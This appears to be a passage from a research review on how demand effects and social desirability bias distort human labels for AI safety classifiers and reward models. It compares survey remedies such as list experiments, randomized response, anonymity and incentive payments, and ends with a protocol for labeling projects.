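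Asking labelers afterward what they thought the study was for can show whether they noticed that certain answers were expected. De Quidt and colleagues used such questions and acknowledge that the replies could themselves contain a demand effect. An open question asked before any list of options is less likely to suggest an answer.

Asking people to guess a study's purpose can't show whether they acted on what they noticed. In the dictator game, for example, cues changed people's beliefs but not how much they gave. These questions also miss cues that people respond to without noticing them.

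A correlation between labelers' ratings and their guesses about what the requester wants can also mislead. If labelers who think she wants strictness give higher harm ratings, they may be trying to please her, or strict people may assume that she agrees with them. It's safer to compare the guesses of groups randomly assigned to different instructions. If their guesses are the same but their labels differ, a conscious wish to please probably didn't cause the difference.

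### Can a questionnaire or an audience reveal image concerns?

Social desirability scales, such as the one by Crowne and Marlowe, are meant to identify people who present themselves too favorably. But someone who says she never gossips may be lying or may be unusually discreet. Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021), in *Are social desirability scales desirable?*, tested these explanations by combining 41 samples totaling 8,980 people who had filled in a scale and played economic games. They reasoned that high scorers should be less generous if the scales detect faking and more generous if they detect real virtue, but the correlation between scale scores and generosity was close to zero.

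This could mean that the scales measure neither faking nor virtue, or that the effects of fakers and virtuous people cancel out. Either way, a project can't use a high score to decide whose labels to correct or discard.

Even a perfect measure of a labeler's need for approval would not be enough to show whether her labels are distorted. In *The Interdependence of Determinants for the Strength and Direction of Social Desirability*, Stocké found that answers about racial attitudes were biased only when respondents had a strong need for approval, a clear sense of which answer was desirable, and a lack of privacy. A labeler with a high score may therefore answer honestly when she works alone or when an item has no obviously respectable answer.

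A project can test for social image concerns more directly by changing who will see the labels, but a null result is hard to interpret. *Social Desirability Bias In Online Surveys* describes experiments in the United States and Denmark that used messages meant to make respondents feel observed from the start. Some messages failed to do this, while others succeeded but didn't change answers to the questions most likely to be sensitive. The paper concludes that researchers should worry less about this bias in online surveys.

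An earlier version, *A Comprehensive Test of the Most Promising Method to Capture Social Desirability*, drew a different lesson from experiments with 5,000 Americans and 3,000 Danes. It treated some outcomes as definitely affected by social desirability and concluded that the method was too risky to use. Both readings are possible. People may not care whether an anonymous researcher is watching, or they may already be adjusting their answers to protect their self-image, with or without an audience. A labeling project should at least ask labelers whether they believed others would see their labels, because otherwise it can't distinguish a failed manipulation from an absence of bias.

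Comparing labelers' own ratings with their predictions of other people's ratings can provide some evidence of distortion, but a gap between the two may only mean that the labelers misjudge others.

### Disagreement and the danger of filtering

Agreement among labelers is not a reliable test for bias, because they may share a bias or disagree without being biased. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse rated prompts as more harmful, while labelers who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ratings. These differences were systematic, though the traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% in combination. By contrast, Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits hardly predicted who had a high inconsistency ratio in the same dataset, so a project can't screen out erratic labelers by demographic group.

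*When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) points out that only some systematic disagreement comes from people who are better informed or directly affected. Groups may also disagree because they feel pressure from different norms.

Projects often remove labelers who give unusual answers, assuming they are clicking at random. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three such filters on two datasets whose creators had already identified spammers with other checks. In one dataset, 123 people, including 19 spammers, rated the safety of 350 items. The filters often removed people who merely disagreed. Fleisig and colleagues advise removing fewer than 5% of labelers this way, because stricter filtering moved the average ratings further from those of the genuine labelers.

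Most spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Suppose the majority calls 80% of items safe. Someone who clicks "safe" every time agrees with the majority on 80% of items, while a careful labeler might agree on only 70%. A filter based on simple agreement would remove the careful labeler first. It would also favor anyone who reliably gives the socially desirable answer, if most other people give it too.

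*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model for keeping group differences while discounting spam. The model estimates a separate correct label for each group and compares labelers with their own group. In simulations with a minority of 20%, its estimates of labelers' reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with their true reliability, compared with 0.58 for a standard model that assumes one correct label for everybody.

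The simulated data matched the model's assumption that everyone in a group shares one view, but members of real groups differ. The model also can't distinguish a group's private opinion from a norm that its members all feel obliged to follow. It needs enough labels from each group, because a lone dissenter's labels look much like a spammer's.

Before removing a labeler, a project should check whether that person gives the same answer to every item or fails items with obvious answers. It should then compare the results with and without the labelers it plans to remove, and check which groups they come from. Suppose 10 of 100 labelers belong to a community that a joke targets, and only those 10 call the joke harmful. Removing the 10% of labelers who agree least with the rest could lower the share who call it harmful from 10% to zero.

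## Which survey remedies work, and which suit safety labels?

No survey remedy reliably gets people to tell the truth about sensitive topics. Researchers who checked two popular techniques, list experiments and randomized response, against individual records found that they were often no more accurate than asking directly. Both techniques hide each person's answer, so a project can't use them to label individual posts. Most labeling projects would probably gain more from paying people the same whatever they answer, keeping names off labels, and explaining the work's purpose without hinting at an expected result.

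### Hiding an answer in a list

In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. A random half see only harmless statements, and the rest see the same list plus a sensitive one. In an example from Bursztyn and colleagues, the short list covers liking coffee, owning a pet and having traveled abroad, and the long list adds having used illegal drugs. If the average count is 1.8 for the short list and 2.3 for the long one, an estimated 50% of people have used drugs.

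This works only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they answer the others. Anyone who answers "four" reveals that the extra statement is true of them, so researchers choose harmless statements that rarely all apply to the same person.

The technique needs a large sample. If counts have a standard deviation of 1 and each group has n people, the standard error of the estimate is

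√(1/n + 1/n) = √(2/n)

The list experiment needs 800 people in each of its two groups to reach a standard error of 0.05, or five percentage points. A direct yes-or-no question needs at most 100 people in total, one-sixteenth as many, because its standard error is at most √(0.25/n).

Finding out whether anyone is hiding the truth takes even more people, because the researcher has to compare the list estimate with a direct one. If the people with the short list also answer the direct question afterward, a project needs about 1,750 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that 10% of people hide the truth.

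People who don't bother to count cause a different problem. Suppose they pick a number about halfway up the list, so they average 1.5 for three statements and 2 for four. The difference is 0.5, as if half of them had confessed. If 32% of innocent people answered like this, the estimate for innocent people would be 16% instead of zero.

### Checking the techniques against records

A list experiment had about this rate of false positives among Ugandan businesses. In *Lies in disguise*, Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent (2025) compared several techniques in surveys of 3,383 businesses whose tax records they could look up. They couldn't see individual answers in the list experiment, so they grouped the businesses by tax record and estimated evasion separately for each group. Any evasion estimated among honest taxpayers is a false positive.

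The table gives the results as Bursztyn and colleagues report them. The true share of evaders was 43%.

| Technique | Estimated share of evaders | Evaders missed | Honest businesses counted as evaders | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 9% | 85% | 5% | 60% |
| List experiment | 20% | 75% | 16% | 59% |
| Randomized response | 30% | 65% | 27% | 57% |

(The review's text puts the list experiment's false positives at about 18%, while its appendix has 16%.)

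Randomized response gave the highest estimate of tax evasion, 30%, and came closest to the actual 43%, but about half of that 30% came from honest businesses (0.57 × 0.27 ≈ 0.15). A researcher without tax records would probably still trust this estimate most, knowing that people hide evasion. None of the techniques did much better than assuming that nobody evades tax, which would be right 57% of the time.

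Markhof and colleagues conclude that when respondents are more confused, researchers can mistake the resulting errors for more honest answers. Making a task slightly more complex greatly increased errors. Development Impact, a World Bank blog, welcomed Chuang and colleagues' consistency tests as a simple way to check whether these survey techniques work. One test gives people two lists that contain the same sensitive statement. But such checks didn't reliably catch the errors in Uganda.

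The totals can even look right when individual answers get worse. In a UK study of voting, the list experiment estimated that 14% of people hadn't voted, close to the true 13%, while the direct question gave 10%. Yet the list experiment counted 43% of nonvoters as voters, compared with 27% for the direct question, and it counted 8% of voters as nonvoters, compared with 2%. The two errors almost canceled:

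0.13 × (1 − 0.43) + 0.87 × 0.08 ≈ 0.14

Reviews of many studies find that list experiments usually produce more admissions than direct questions. Without records to check against, we can't tell how many of the extra admissions are true.

### Randomized response

Randomized response uses chance to protect people. In the simplest version, a person flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers the question truthfully. If it lands tails, she says yes regardless. Nobody can tell whether a yes is a confession. If a share π of people have done the thing in question, the share who say yes is

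P = ½ + ½π, so π = 2P − 1

If 80 of 100 people say yes, the estimate is 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 60%.

People who don't trust the procedure have little reason to be honest. In a study by Coutts and Jann that Bursztyn and colleagues review, fewer than 23% of participants believed that randomized response gave them complete anonymity, although more than 79% said they had fully understood the instructions.

In the coin version of randomized response, an innocent person who gets tails has to say yes, which can feel like a false confession. In an experiment by Leslie John and colleagues, about 23% of people lied about where they were. When asked directly, 19% admitted it, but randomized response gave an impossible estimate of −26%. With the coin version, that estimate would mean only 37% of people said yes, although about half should have got tails. John and colleagues found that the technique can make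 a question seem more sensitive, so people become more guarded.

Randomized response did better than direct questioning among Dutch participants known to have committed social security fraud. Two versions produced fraud estimates of 43% and 49%, compared with 25% for direct questions in person and 19% for direct questions on a computer. But because every participant had committed fraud, a yes given out of confusion also counted as correct.

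### Auditing a workforce

A safety classifier or reward model learns from judgments about individual items. A labeler who says only that three of four statements are true of her hasn't given a usable judgment on any of them. A project could estimate the share of people who find a post harmful, but with 1,600 people per post, 1,000 posts would take 1.6 million answers. If five labelers per post answered using a coin, the standard error would be about 39 percentage points when half of people find the post harmful.

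These techniques are better suited to auditing a workforce. A project could give two groups of labelers a list of statements, such as "I mostly work in the evening", and ask how many are true of them. One group's list would also include "I have changed a label to please the requester". Comparing the groups' average counts would estimate how common the practice is without exposing anyone, but it wouldn't identify the labels that need correcting.

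An outside researcher could start by asking labelers directly and anonymously whether they change labels, which is much cheaper. In the studies that checked answers against records, at most 5% of people who hadn't done something undesirable said they had when asked directly. The share of labelers who admit to changing labels is therefore probably a rough minimum for the share who change them, unless very few do.

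### Promising anonymity

A promise of anonymity is easy to make and leaves each label usable. People seem more willing to admit to drug use or tax evasion when promised anonymity, but Bursztyn and colleagues consider the evidence limited. In one set of money games, making participants anonymous to the experimenter had no significant effect on their choices. Stressing anonymity can also backfire by suggesting that there is something to fear.

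Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed about 150 Mechanical Turk workers. About 80% said they would answer untruthfully if they felt a question violated their privacy, and 52% said this of questions about their age. A project that asks labelers for personal details to compare groups may therefore reduce their trust and collect false answers.

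Projects can make a promise of anonymity more believable by collecting less information. In a study of attitudes to immigration, researchers used petitions and could see only how many people in each group had signed. Similarly, a labeling platform could pay its workers itself and send the project their labels with names and worker numbers removed.

### Asking about other people and using forgiving wording

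Privacy doesn't make answers more honest when people want to think well of themselves. Third-person questions are meant to make honesty more comfortable for them. Vicarious labeling, which asks labelers to predict other people's reactions, is one example. Asking people how their friends and family will vote has improved election forecasts. But labelers seldom know each other, and those who predicted the reactions of people with different politics were little more accurate than if they had given their own.

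Another approach is to ask some people what others would say and different people what others truly think. Bursztyn and his coauthors did this in two studies of support for policies, found little difference between the answers, and inferred that social desirability bias was limited. A labeling project could ask both questions about an ugly joke. If labelers think many of their colleagues would call it harmful without believing it, they probably perceive a norm of calling such jokes harmful, though they may be wrong about their colleagues.

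Answers about other people also depend on the wording. When Markhof and colleagues asked businesses about others' tax compliance instead of noncompliance, the average answer differed by 8.9 percentage points.

Forgiving wording tells people that different answers are normal. A survey might begin with "People vary in how closely they follow public-health recommendations" before asking what the respondent did. The evidence is mixed:

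- Face-saving answer options modestly improved the accuracy of reports about voting.
- A study of four sensitive topics, including drunk driving and cheating on a partner, found no consistent effect.
- In another study, forgiving wording made the topic seem more sensitive, especially to interviewers.

Bursztyn and colleagues recommend keeping the introduction under 25 words and leaving out moral terms such as "responsible".

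Forgiving wording can itself create a demand effect. Telling raters that "many people find these jokes harmless" makes it easier for them to be lenient, but also suggests that the requester wants leniency. "People disagree about these posts, and we want your own view" is safer because it doesn't favor either answer.

### Paying for accuracy or agreement

Payments can make people more truthful when researchers can check the answers. For example, Americans disagree less along party lines about the unemployment rate if they earn money for getting it right. But as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out, a preference comparison typically has no true label, because people can legitimately prefer different answers.

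One remedy is to pay bonuses only on questions with known answers. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 people on Prolific compared chatbot answers and earned a bonus worth half their base pay if they got the hidden check questions right. Realistic check questions seemed to identify careful labelers better than questions that told people which answer to give.

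The realistic questions were comparisons on which a reward model was more than 99.99% certain. But a reward model can be certain because earlier labelers all conformed to the same norm. People should therefore review the check questions and remove any on which reasonable labelers could disagree.

Paying labelers to agree is riskier. Suppose that 60% of labelers privately think a joke is harmful, and each earns ten cents for matching another labeler chosen at random. Someone who finds the joke harmless expects four cents if she says so and six if she calls it harmful. If everyone in her position switches, all labelers call the joke harmful. Agreement rises from 52% of pairs (0.6² + 0.4²) to 100%, and the labels no longer show that 40% of labelers think the joke is harmless.

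The Bayesian truth serum, Prelec's method for rewarding honesty, gives higher scores to answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of labelers call the joke harmless, but the typical prediction was 25%. That answer scores log(0.40 / 0.25), or 0.47, while "harmful" scores log(0.60 / 0.75), or −0.22. The full scheme also rewards accurate predictions. The method relies on people treating their own view as evidence about what others think, and so expecting it to be more common than others predict. If they do, they should expect to score highest by answering honestly.

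*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses truth serum and agreement payments as ways to get honest feedback for RLHF. But the theory usually assumes that everyone has the same initial expectations about how people will answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies a related method to language models, calls this assumption unrealistic and proves that a large and diverse group can make up for differing expectations. Labelers also have to believe that the others are honest. If a labeler expects everyone else to call a joke harmful whatever they think, an honest answer may no longer earn the highest payment.

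*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested social and financial incentives on online workers doing a content analysis task. Workers were more accurate when they had financial incentives and were also asked to think about how their peers would respond. Most other incentives had weak effects. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* reports that a bonus scheme called peer truth serum corrected biases workers shared and raised accuracy by up to 80%.

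These results are encouraging for tasks where researchers can measure accuracy. But people may have earned more by paying closer attention, so the results don't show that the same payments would get them to reveal an embarrassing opinion. In Uganda, truth serum put tax evasion at 10%, barely above the 9% that businesses admitted to when asked directly.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes payments as often impractical and proposes a training method that gives labelers less reason to steer the model by misreporting. The method wouldn't help with a labeler who misreports to look decent, because she isn't trying to influence the model.

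### Matching the remedy to the motive

Bursztyn and colleagues advise choosing a remedy based on what people are trying to protect. The table adds demand effects, which need a separate remedy, and lists possible responses for a labeling project.

| Motive | Remedies from surveys and experiments | What a labeling project can do |
|---|---|---|
| Material cost | Randomized response, list experiments | Pay the same for any answer to a subjective item, and hide labels from whoever assigns future work |
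| Social image | Anonymity promises, list experiments | Keep names hidden from the requester and other labelers |
| Self-image | Third-person questions, forgiving wording | Say that people disagree, without favoring either side |
| Pleasing the requester | Hiding the hypothesis, neutral wording | Give no expected result or target for the number of flags |

The risk of losing pay is probably the best place to start, because requesters control it and labelers have good reason to worry about it. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers reported having work rejected or going unpaid. Interviews with nine workers for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) also suggest that employment conditions can bias subjective labels, though they can't show by how much.

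### Should labelers know what their labels are for?

Blinding, which means not telling labelers the purpose of their task, may reduce demand effects. Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser (2011), in *The online laboratory*, argue that online workers who don't know they are in an experiment can't try to produce the result the experimenter expects. Blinding also limits strategic answers, since labelers who don't know they are training a filter can't try to push it in the direction they prefer.

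Even a labeler who doesn't suspect an experiment knows that someone requested the labels. Díaz and colleagues describe research in which workers tended to judge ambiguous items from the requester's standpoint, often with little knowledge of the requester's goals. Withholding the purpose may therefore leave labelers guessing at those goals from worse information. Labelers also need to know the purpose when the right label depends on it, as with a filter for a children's site.

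In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 69% of workers said that knowing the purpose of a confusing subjective question would have helped them answer it. This is good evidence that workers want to know the purpose, but the survey didn't test whether knowing it improves their labels. In Chandler and Kapelner's experiment, knowing the purpose didn't make workers significantly more accurate.

Labelers also need information to protect themselves. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) describes a composite case in which a worker accepts a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations" and finds messages sent to a suicide hotline. The worker can't sleep for days and says they would have avoided the task if they had been warned. Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 people who design such tasks, and many saw a trade-off between disclosing risks and data quality.

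CrowdWorkSheets is a set of questions that helps requesters document how they collect labels. The questions cover what risks a task posed and whether annotators knew about them beforehand. It also advises requesters to think about how much to disclose, but doesn't tell them to always state the purpose. Qian and colleagues criticize such frameworks for treating disclosure as a design consideration instead of an ethical obligation.

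Díaz and colleagues imagine a team that collects toxicity labels for 20,000 tweets. The team warns annotators about slurs, explains the purpose of the task, and says it expects people to interpret the tweets differently. It accepts that some will "simply give answers they think we want" and assumes these answers are randomly distributed. That assumption is doubtful, because annotators who think the team wants strictness will all err in the same direction.

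A project can avoid much of this dispute by deciding separately what to tell labelers about risks, uses and expected results. Labelers need to know the risks before they agree to take part. They should usually know how the project will use their labels, since some may object to helping with a particular product. They don't need to know which result the requester expects. A neutral description might read: "These posts may contain racist or sexual insults. Your labels will help train a filter. Blocking too much and blocking too little are both mistakes."

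If even a neutral statement of purpose could affect the labels, the project can warn people about the content first and explain the purpose after they have labeled some items. Labelers should then be able to withdraw their labels without losing pay. Those who withdraw may hold different views from those who stay. If opponents of strict filters withdraw more often, for example, the remaining labels will be too strict, so the project should report how many people withdrew.

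Researchers sometimes use a cover story instead. In one experiment on attitudes to immigration, they presented information about the number of immigrants by asking people whether they had heard a story in the news. A milder option, which doesn't require misleading labelers, is to vary several details at once. To test how an author's race affects labels, a project could also vary the author's age and hometown so that race stands out less, though labelers may still notice it.

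De Quidt and colleagues conclude that good design is normally enough to limit demand effects in experiments. If the same is true of labeling, projects would lose little by giving up most secrecy, but nobody has tested this on labelers of harmful content.

### A protocol for labeling projects

The steps below are in roughly the order a project would take them. "Tested on labelers" means a study tried the step, or its opposite, on people doing labeling work. It doesn't mean the step removes demand effects or social desirability bias.

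| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Say whether labelers should give their own view or apply written rules, and write detailed rules if they should apply them. | Tested on labelers: detailed rules greatly increased agreement |
| 2. Name the kinds of upsetting content in advance, and let people decline without penalty. | Untested for its effect on labels, but necessary for consent |
| 3. Describe the use of the labels neutrally, and don't mention an expected result. | Borrowed from surveys and experiments |
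| 4. Pay the same for any answer to a subjective item, and check only items with uncontroversial answers. | Checks tested on labelers for carelessness; effect on honesty untested |
| 5. Hide labelers' identities from the requester and each other. | Borrowed from surveys, with limited evidence |
| 6. Collect each labeler's own answer before showing her anyone else's, including a language model's. | Tested on labelers: seeing suggestions changed their labels |
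| 7. At the end, repeat some items with demand treatments. | Borrowed from experiments |
| 8. Have an outsider ask anonymously whether people changed labels to please the requester or look decent. | Borrowed from surveys |
| 9. Explain anything the project held back, including the demand treatments, and let people withdraw their labels. | Untested for its effect on labels |

A small project could begin with the first four steps, which need few or no extra labels. Red-teaming projects should also have someone other than the attacker judge whether an attack succeeded.

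Hiding identities makes it harder to compare a labeler's repeated ratings. The platform can solve this by giving each labeler a random code for the project, so the requester can match ratings without learning who gave them. This works as long as the platform doesn't share its list linking codes to names and the labelers believe that it won't.
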